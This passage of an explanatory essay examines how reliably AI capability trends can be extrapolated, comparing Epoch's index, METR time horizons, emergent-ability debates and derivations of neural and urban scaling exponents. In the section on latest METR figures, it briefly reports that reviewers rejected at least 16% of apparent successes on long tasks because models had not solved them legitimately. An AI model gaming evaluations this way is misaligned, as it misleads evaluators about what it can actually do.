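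When exponents differ, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold, so it shows no progress against them. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) had found a similar sensitivity in image recognition, where the required compute halved every 7.7 months for models with 60% accuracy and every 0.7 months for models with 88%.

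### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single tests cannot support a long time series, because new models soon score close to 100% on them. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method of Ho and colleagues. It assumes that model m's score on test b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty, α the steepness of the test and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Since many models share some tests, the fit can rank two models that have none in common. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

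In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. The faster growth began with the first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The faster rate is based on 13 models that set records, from OpenAI's o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

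Extending the line to 12 November 2026 gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied it. A score of 174 is about five months ahead of the line and just inside the top of the interval. A lucky measurement is less likely because two companies reached that level, but two models released within days of each other are not enough to tell whether the slope has changed or the line has shifted up once without changing slope.

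The evidence for the earlier change of pace is better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of each series and compared their predictions for later models. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall on three of four measures, including the index and METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Several accelerating curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so the data establish that progress sped up but not which curve it followed. Those three measures emphasise programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. The fourth, which gives models few attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

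An automatic search for breaks in a trend is less reliable. When Ho and colleagues ran one on simulated data with steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time.

### Counting only the record-holders

A line fitted only to record-holders ignores the months in which nobody set a record. By the end of August 2026 Epoch AI's line had reached 165, but the best score was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set in June. A model is also more likely to enter the series when measurement error happens to raise its score. GPT-5 Pro, for example, took the record from GPT-5 by 0.3 points, although its own score was uncertain by about two points. This selection raises the whole line, but makes it steeper only if the errors grow over time.

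More releases can raise the record score even if the typical model does not improve. The best of 10 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 40 is 2.16 above it. If model scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, going from 10 releases to 40 raises the expected record by about 2.5 points. The shuffled Colombian wages showed a related effect, since larger samples included more of the rare high earners.

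Epoch AI's table of scores allows a rough check of how much the number of models released affects the record. The 10 models released in July and August 2025 have an average score of 143, and the 17 released in the same months of 2026 have an average of 155. The standard deviation is about 4 points in both years. Going from 10 models to 17 should raise the expected best score by about one point, but the average itself rose by 12, nearly as much as the record. For that year at least, the trend reflects better models far more than a larger number of them. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that its conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, including one limited to the main releases of three companies and one that filled in a value for every day.

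Selection distorts claims about efficiency much more. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro. Among the major developers, that model's compute fell 50-fold over the period. When they added small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Small developers supply many more models, including variants adapted for particular purposes, and the calculation keeps only the most extreme one. The result describes the luckiest or most specialised small model, and is weak evidence of what an average developer could achieve with the same compute.

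### What a time trend can predict

A forecaster does not need to separate the effects of compute and training methods to predict what the best public model will score in six months. If budgets, methods and the number of competitors keep changing at their recent rates, the combined trend will continue, however much each contributes. The forecast can even be more reliable than one built from separate estimates of the causes. Ho and colleagues' range for algorithmic progress was from nothing to 50-fold a year, but they estimated the total rise in frontier capability at 0.55 units a year, with an interval of only 0.45 to 0.67.

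The trend fails when the mix of published models changes. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models arrived at that point. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, which begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, does much worse. Extended to August 2025, it predicts a score of 138, but GPT-5 scored 150.

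Nor can a time trend say what would happen if compute stopped growing. With a fixed slope and a rising level, as Ho and colleagues assume, capability would still increase by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the recent pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sketches an extreme alternative based on the results of Gundlach and colleagues. In place of the usual assumption that capability equals algorithmic quality A times training compute T, it considers

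capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help here only while A is below T. If compute stays fixed, capability rises until A reaches T and then stops at T². While A and T grow together, either formula can produce steady progress, so we can't tell from a history of rising records which formula would hold if compute stopped growing.

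## What is lost when task results are combined into one score?

Each point on a capability trend is a combined score. A test marks each answer as a pass or a fail and averages the marks over hundreds of questions, and an index such as Epoch AI's combines many tests. Pass-or-fail marking can make steady progress look like a jump, while averaging can smooth a series of jumps into what looks like a gradual rise.

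### From steady progress to a jump

Suppose an arithmetic problem has a ten-token answer that earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.97 raises the expected score from 0.35 to 0.74.

Since the loss on a token is −ln p, an answer of k tokens has

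score = e^(−k × loss per token)

The table applies this formula to a ten-token answer, assuming that the loss on its tokens halves with every tenfold increase in training compute.

| Training compute | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 71% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 84% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 92% | 42% |
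| 10,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 65% |

The loss follows a single power law throughout, but the score stays near zero and then climbs. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would score zero about nine times out of ten. A researcher who tested only that model and the one with 1,000 times its compute would see the score rise from zero to about 42%.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. By their definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, GPT-3 versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly do arithmetic, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion.

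Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. When they counted how many tokens of an arithmetic answer were wrong, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero got a few right. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the option the model ranks highest is correct. The zeros resemble the American counties with no charging stations, since in both cases a small sample can hide a low but positive rate.

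Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact-match marking could disguise gradual gains, but they considered the explanation incomplete because some multiple-choice tasks showed jumps too. A multiple-choice answer has only one step, so errors can't compound, but its mark can still jump. If the right option's probability rises from 0.32 to 0.36 while its strongest rival's falls from 0.35 to 0.33, the mark goes from 0 to 1. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that this also makes such scores hard to forecast, because a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the particular wrong options as well as that of the right one.

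Some jumps in task scores remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with up to 32 billion parameters. On several tests, including school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the training loss fell below about 2.2, then began to rise. This pattern remained when they used continuous metrics. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from this and later work that careful choice of metrics makes scaling on tasks less irregular, but not regular. In 2025 Li and colleagues still described forecasting new abilities as an open question.

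All-or-nothing marking is often the right measure of usefulness, because a program with one wrong token may not run. For forecasting, it is safer to extrapolate the smooth quantity and then convert it to a score. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 by averaging the logarithm of the pass rate on programming problems. By the formula above, that logarithm is −k times the loss, so it should follow a power law if the loss does. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted the average accurately, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

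### From many jumps to a smooth curve

Averages can also hide real jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it first learns the quanta that are useful most often.

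Let the k-th most useful quantum matter for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(1+α). After the network has learned n quanta, the share of predictions that need a missing one is the sum of all the later terms, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α

which is the Chinchilla form with unlimited data. With α = 0.5, a network that has 100 quanta lacks what it needs for 7.6% of predictions. Learning the next quantum lowers that by only 0.04 percentage points, so the average hardly moves even though one ability has appeared all at once.

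Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial mixture of hundreds of small logic puzzles, some far more common than others. The loss on each puzzle dropped abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law. The results on real text were less clear. Across the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens fell suddenly at a certain size, but on many others it fell gradually. Predicting those tokens may depend on several quanta at once, or the learning may not be all-or-nothing.

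Later work has made the mathematics firmer. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues solved a simplified version of the puzzle task and closely predicted when a small network would learn each puzzle (*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, 2024). Ren, Nichani and colleagues proved for a class of simple networks that abrupt learning of single tasks can add up to a power law (*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, 2025). Both groups built the power law into the tasks, so they have shown that the mechanism can work, but not that it explains the loss of language models.

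The published Chinchilla fits allow a rough check of the model. If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples, the number of quanta learned from D training tokens is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the data exponent should be α/(1+α), or 0.26 for a parameter exponent of 0.35. Hoffmann's original data exponent of 0.28 was close to this, but Besiroglu's corrected one is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The simplest version of the model therefore fits the corrected estimate worse than the flawed one. A version in which n is not proportional to N could still fit.

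A smooth loss curve is compatible with both abrupt and gradual learning, so it can't show when a particular ability will appear. Likewise, the slope across cities couldn't show how a single city would change, because it was compatible with very different paths.

### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on each task. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They accurately predicted the average error of two large models over 17 tasks from runs that used a twentieth of the compute. They had chosen tasks on which small models already did clearly better than chance, which leaves out the tasks on which performance is most likely to improve suddenly as models grow.

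In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data of this kind one task at a time. A straight line relating loss to a transformed version of the task score fitted closely for only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the others, scores jumped, got worse with scale, or followed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes in the set-up, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the trend completely. The 39% figure comes from one collection of fairly small models, many of which scored near chance on the harder tasks, so it may not apply to larger models.

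The OLMo ladder is one of the better-documented successes. Bhagia and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters at four ratios of tokens to parameters, from 20 to 200, and predicted task scores in two steps:

1. They fitted the Chinchilla form to the loss on a task's correct answers.
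2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy.

The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the targets. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Errors were larger on tasks whose scores fluctuated more during training.

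This is a demanding test, because the targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model and had 570 and 385 tokens per parameter, well outside the ladder's range. The forecasts succeeded even though the ladder had only about half the variety of ratios that Kricheli and colleagues require. Meta similarly forecast the accuracy of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It extrapolated from far smaller runs, using older Llama models for the second step, and its forecast was only slightly too low.

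*DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to predict which of two training corpora will produce the better large model. It trained models on 25 corpora, at sizes up to 1 billion parameters and with three random starts. The simplest method was to train a model of one small size on each corpus and choose the corpus whose model did better. At 150 million parameters, this method identified the better corpus for the billion-parameter models in about 80% of comparisons. Eight scaling laws, each using several model sizes, failed to beat it for the same compute.

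The target models also had 100 tokens per parameter, so that ratio does not explain this failure. Noise is a more likely reason, because each law needs several fitted parameters per corpus, and errors in them can outweigh the small differences between corpora. If the curves for two corpora rarely cross, a comparison at one size already gives the right order. *DataDecide* is therefore evidence against using these laws to rank similar recipes, but weaker evidence on whether they can predict a score. The choice of metric also mattered. Comparing small models by the probability they gave to correct answers, instead of by accuracy, let the researchers predict the better corpus over 80% of the time on five well-known tests with 0.01% of the target's compute.

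*Small-Scale Experiments* reports a 2025 finding that loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size, network design and even tokenizer, provided the training data stay the same. A curve that converts loss into a score may therefore be wrong for a corpus other than the one it was fitted on, even if the losses are equal.

### All jobs and jobs by sector

City statistics also combine quantities that scale differently. Total employment in European cities is almost proportional to population, but across French metropolitan areas, manufacturing jobs grow more slowly than population and managerial jobs grow faster.

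When a total is the sum of several power laws, its slope at any city size is the average of their exponents, weighted by each sector's share s of the total:

slope of the total = s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + …

If a quarter of a city's jobs are in manufacturing, with an exponent of 0.85, and the rest are in services, with an exponent of 1.05, the slope for total jobs at that city's size is exactly 1. A city ten times larger has 10.2 times as many jobs, which looks like proportional growth, but manufacturing jobs increase only 7.1 times and service jobs 11.2 times.

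An average test score can hide a change in mix in the same way. It rises by 5 points whether every task improves by 5 or half the tasks improve by 10 and the others not at all. This parallel is an inference from the arithmetic, and it is limited because test results have no common unit. Factory and hospital jobs add up to a meaningful total without weights, but the designers of a test have to decide how much a correct history answer counts relative to a working program.

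### METR's common unit

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as a common unit for different kinds of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, times them on each task and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks, experts estimated the time instead.

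Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks the attempts. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that a large group of similar tasks doesn't dominate the fit. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

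80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an h of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

A model's time horizon doesn't show which tasks it can do, because tasks that take people equally long differ greatly in difficulty for a given model. A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task, or that it can work alone for 12 hours, since models usually finish much faster than people. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over 2 hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result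 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if human time alone determined the odds of success.

### Choices that move the horizon

In a March research note, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 under other reasonable assumptions. Some of the values below are calculated from the percentage changes METR reported.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
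| METR's standard fit | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Same β for every model | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 51 minutes |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5.3 hours | 61 minutes |

In the third row, giving the model a better record on easy tasks actually lowers its 50% horizon, because the curve no longer has to flatten to fit a few surprising failures. The noise correction matters because METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest. By contrast, dropping the family weights changed results by less than 10%.

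METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these methods. Even in the standard fit, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), who works at METR and reports the interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The estimate fell to 7.2 hours on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. The original suite also depended on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that the best models had reached in 2025.

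In this case, the threshold changes the horizon by a factor of ten. It affects the trend less, since METR finds similar growth at 50% and 80%. But that agreement is weak support for either trend, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. The two trends agree by construction when β is the same for every model, and that version predicted held-out results best.

New tasks changed the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, to 31. The time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which corresponds to an increase in annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, and their confidence intervals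 overlap.

Errors that affect all tasks equally have much less effect on the slope. Doubling every human time would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged, just as a boundary that adds the same share to every city doesn't change the exponent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

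Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the doubling time. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings in 35 months. If METR had overstated only the last figure, by a factor of two, the true doubling time would be 158 days instead of 138. METR can't exclude such an error, because it timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, but has no data to test it.

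### Equal multiples, unequal gains

On METR's graph, the distance from 3 to 30 minutes is the same as from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard for a model. They replaced the logarithm of human time in the fitted formula with a flexible curve that could rise steeply or stay flat, and estimated a separate difficulty for each task.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks at either end of that range were about equally difficult for AI, so a model's horizon could move through it with little real improvement. Their method predicted held-out results better than the standard one on all 12 measures, and most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

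The overall trend does not depend on converting ability into hours. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without that conversion, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's graph is therefore a good record of general ability on these tasks, but its labels in minutes and hours are less reliable in the flat range. Difficulty also may not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time beyond the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours, but a forecast of month-long horizons assumes that it will.

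### The latest figures and their limits

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that by October the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. It also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the models had not solved them legitimately.

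The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require reading a computer screen. OpenAI found no relation between a model's success on one set of paid programming jobs and the price of each job, which is a plausible stand-in for working time.

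*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR hours, which may account for some of the gap. But given METR's own results for screen-based work, gaps this large are not surprising when the mix of tasks changes.

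Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since published new METR evaluations, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), and warned that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

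## Does explaining an exponent make it safer to extrapolate?

Researchers who know only a fitted exponent cannot predict where the trend will end. If they also know what produces the exponent, they can check whether the same cause will still operate in a larger city or a larger model. Urban scaling and neural scaling both have theories that derive exponents from simpler assumptions. Several very different urban theories give nearly the same values.

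### Bettencourt's derivation

In *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, Bettencourt (2013) traced urban exponents to the way people meet. His argument has four steps, in which X is the population.

1. People produce wealth, inventions and crime by interacting. Each person covers a limited strip of ground, so the number of people they meet depends on how crowded the ground is.
2. Everyone must be able to reach every part of the city, including a newcomer with a minimal income. That income rises with population density, and the cost of crossing the city rises with its width, the square root of its area. The two stay in balance only if land area grows as X^(2/3).
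3. Streets, pipes and cables grow gradually as people arrive, and each resident needs a length of network equal to the typical distance between neighbours. That distance shrinks as X^(−1/6), so the network for X people grows as X^(5/6).
4. People meet in streets and other public spaces, not all over the city's land. Each of the X residents therefore meets others in proportion to X/X^(5/6), and total output grows as X^(7/6).

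By this reasoning, a city with 64 times the population of another has 16 times the land, 32 times the network and 128 times the output, so its output per head is twice as high.

A simpler version of the model assumed that people met over the whole land area, which gave an output exponent of 4/3. Bettencourt considered this too high and added the network. The 2007 exponents were already known, so the match with 7/6 is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The second step, in which the newcomer's income has to cover the cost of crossing the city, matters just as much. If the average income had to cover it instead, the same algebra would give 5/4 for output and 3/4 for the network.

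Bettencourt found an exponent of 0.849 for road lanes in 415 American urban areas in 2006, with a 95% interval of 0.811 to 0.887 that includes the theory's prediction of 5/6. The exponent for the output of 363 metropolitan areas was 1.126, with an interval of 1.103 to 1.149 that excludes the predicted 7/6. If one city has 100 times the population of another, the theory implies that its output per head is 2.15 times as high, while the fitted exponent implies 1.79 times.

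The theory has a parameter that can absorb this gap. Bettencourt calls it H, and it describes how thoroughly people's journeys cover the city. When H is 1, a trip as long as the city is wide can reach any part of it. In general, the two exponents are 1 + δ and 1 − δ, where

δ = H / (4 + 2H)

An H of about 0.67 gives exponents of 1.126 for output and 0.874 for roads, which both fit the American data. But once H is fitted to the data, the theory predicts only that the two exponents add up to 2. The American exponents add up to 1.975, which is consistent with 2 given their margins of error. Bettencourt also reports that output per head multiplied by road volume per head does not vary with city size. This is the same test, because the exponent of that product is the sum of the two exponents minus 2.

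### Other routes to the same exponents

*Mathematical models to explain the origin of urban scaling laws* (Ribeiro and Rybski, 2023) compares more than a dozen models. Some use fractal dimensions, which measure how fully something fills space. A line has dimension 1, a filled plane 2 and a solid 3.

| Premise | Exponent for output |
|---|---|
| The chance that two people interact falls with distance r as 1/r^γ | 2 − γ/(dimension of the population) |
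| People fill tall buildings, while streets stay on the ground | 2 − (dimension of streets)/(dimension of the population) |
| A project needs q collaborators besides its founder | 1 + q × (exponent for contacts per person) |
| An activity needs many skills, and larger cities have more of them | 1 + a term that grows with the number of skills |

The second model, by Molinero and Thurner, comes closest to an independent prediction. They measured the two dimensions from the layout of thousands of cities and found a ratio of about 0.86, as Ribeiro and Rybski (2021) report in an earlier version of the review. This ratio gives exponents of 1.14 for output and 0.86 for infrastructure. Both lie inside Bettencourt's American intervals, and 1.14 fits the output data better than 7/6 does. But all the measured cities were European, and Ribeiro and Rybski question whether the ratio holds elsewhere.

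They also show why such matches are easy to obtain. In any model where output comes from contacts between pairs of people, the exponent is about 1.15 whenever the chance that two residents interact falls as population to the power −0.85. A match confirms that rate of decline but not its cause. Three research groups independently developed models in which interaction weakens with distance, and Ribeiro and Rybski take the models' agreement as strong support for the idea. But the models agree only for certain parameter values, which nobody fixed in advance.

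Comparing different kinds of output distinguishes the models better. Bettencourt's simplest version gives an exponent of 7/6 (about 1.17) for both wages and patents, but the 2007 paper's American exponents were 1.12 for wages and 1.27 for patents, and both confidence intervals exclude 7/6. The last two models in the table imply larger exponents for activities that need more people or skills, which is consistent with the larger exponent for patents. Their advantage is modest, because the patent exponent is sensitive to which towns are in the sample. The skills model can also fit almost any exponent above 1 unless someone counts the required skills independently.

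The evidence on land area is also unclear. Ribeiro and Rybski cite a study of 38 countries in which the data supported an exponent of 5/6 for 18 countries, while for 17 the exponent was indistinguishable from 1.

### A data exponent from the statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues derived a neural exponent from two measurable properties of text. The first, γ, describes how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the preceding text gets longer. After n tokens, the uncertainty above its long-run floor falls as n^(−γ). The second, β, describes how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n apart, the strength of the link falls as n^(−β). This β is not the data exponent of the Chinchilla form.

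The derivation concerns models that are large enough for only the amount of training text, D, to limit them.

1. Random noise in any statistic estimated from D tokens shrinks as D^(−1/2).
2. A link between tokens n apart stands out from the noise only if n^(−β) is larger than about D^(−1/2). The greatest usable distance, or horizon, therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. If the network quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, the loss it could still remove is the uncertainty that remains at that distance, horizon^(−γ).
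4. Substituting the second result into the third gives a removable loss that falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens, and measured γ from the losses of trained networks at different context lengths.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent (standard error) | Fitted exponent (95% interval) |
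|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 (0.013) | 0.149 to 0.175 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 (0.025) | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The fitted intervals in the table use all the available data sizes, 12 for TinyStories and 8 for WikiText. When Cagnetta and colleagues used only the five smallest TinyStories datasets, the interval was 0.177 to 0.195, which includes the prediction, but it drifted downwards as they added larger datasets. They fitted these slopes on logarithmic axes without subtracting an irreducible loss. Leaving in an irreducible loss would cause such a drift, and it would also help to explain why both exponents are far below the 0.37 that Besiroglu's group found for the Chinchilla data.

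A second test is harder to pass by luck. The theory implies that the learning curves for different context lengths n have the same shape, so dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make them coincide. They did for both collections of text, except that the curves for a Llama-style network on TinyStories aligned best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would make the predicted exponent 0.25, but that network's overall loss still fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

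### Power laws without power laws in the data

Many older theories trace neural scaling laws to power laws in the data. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, for instance, the usefulness of separate pieces of knowledge follows a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* tested whether scaling laws require such a pattern.

The experiment used a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 53,000 links. A walker moved between points, choosing among the links at its current position with equal probability. Small transformers learned to predict the next point, with each point treated as a token. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the probabilities of the steps followed a power law, and the dependence between past and future positions decayed exponentially.

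The loss nevertheless fell towards a floor as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The power law's mean squared error was about 7 times smaller than an exponential curve's when model size varied, and 24 times smaller when the amount of data varied. As with web text, this comparison does not rule out curves that resemble a power law more than an exponential does.

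Part of the explanation may be sampling error. A program that only counted how often each step occurred would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. The transformers improved more slowly, so ten times more data would reduce their excess loss to about 18% of its previous value, compared with 10% for the counting program.

The study then made the training sequences gradually more like real text, using two-layer transformers and the same training settings throughout.

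| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on the network | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Tokens chosen only from the preceding token, with frequencies from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Individual fits vary by roughly 0.1 around most of these averages, so only the large differences are clear. Factors other than complexity also affect the exponents. A smaller random network of 1,000 points gave a parameter exponent of 0.67, compared with 1.03 for the larger one. On web text, a more conventional way of scaling the model's settings, along with longer passages and larger batches, changed the exponents to 0.35 for parameters and 0.51 for data. The change in the data exponent is a problem for any theory in which the text alone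 determines it.

These experiments show that a power law in the loss does not require one in the data. They do not show that language models learn by the same mechanism as networks trained on random walks, and power laws might still develop inside the trained networks. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues could also be right about language without applying to all kinds of data. In a random walk, only the current position helps to predict the next one, so looking further back adds nothing. All the improvement comes from learning to use nearby information better, which their theory assumes happens quickly.

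### Where should the laws bend?

A theory adds most to a fitted curve when it specifies the conditions under which the exponent should change. Bettencourt's theory implies that superlinear output fades as H approaches zero, when a city splits into districts whose residents rarely reach one another. Existing tests check this only indirectly, because researchers infer H from the exponents instead of measuring people's journeys.

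Bettencourt also derives an upper limit on the product of output per head and road volume per head. When this product reaches about eight times the level at which a city is most productive, the cost of moving around exceeds the benefits of meeting, and the city may split into separate regions. The American cities in the study stayed below this limit, but the most productive level was estimated from those same cities. The limit also does not show when population growth alone would become a problem, because in the theory the product does not depend on population.

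Other urban models make different predictions:

- If interaction falls off faster with distance than a critical rate, output becomes proportional to population. If video calls make distance matter less, the exponent should rise. Ribeiro and Rybski note that researchers still have to establish how the effect of distance changes over time.
- In a model by Pumain and colleagues, an activity scales superlinearly while it is new and concentrated in large cities, linearly as it spreads, and sublinearly once it is mature. Bettencourt instead predicts constant exponents, and cites 40 years of American wages in support. Both could be right, because total wages combine industries at different stages.
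- If superlinearity were only the sampling effect that Gómez-Liévano and colleagues found in Colombian wages, it would disappear in large cities. In a city of 100,000, the effect would require someone one standard deviation above the median to produce about 120 times as much as the median person.

None of the models that Ribeiro and Rybski reviewed includes time in its equations, so even a correct explanation of differences between cities would not forecast how a single city grows.

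Cagnetta and colleagues predict more specifically when their law should fail. It should fail when the horizon approaches the longest passage the network can read, because more data can then no longer extend the horizon. When they trained networks with several passage lengths, the predicted slope fitted better for longer passages. The law should also fail for networks that learn slowly from the information within their horizon, such as shallow ones. For one transformer trained on TinyStories, they confirmed that learning within the horizon was fast enough at context lengths up to 12 tokens.

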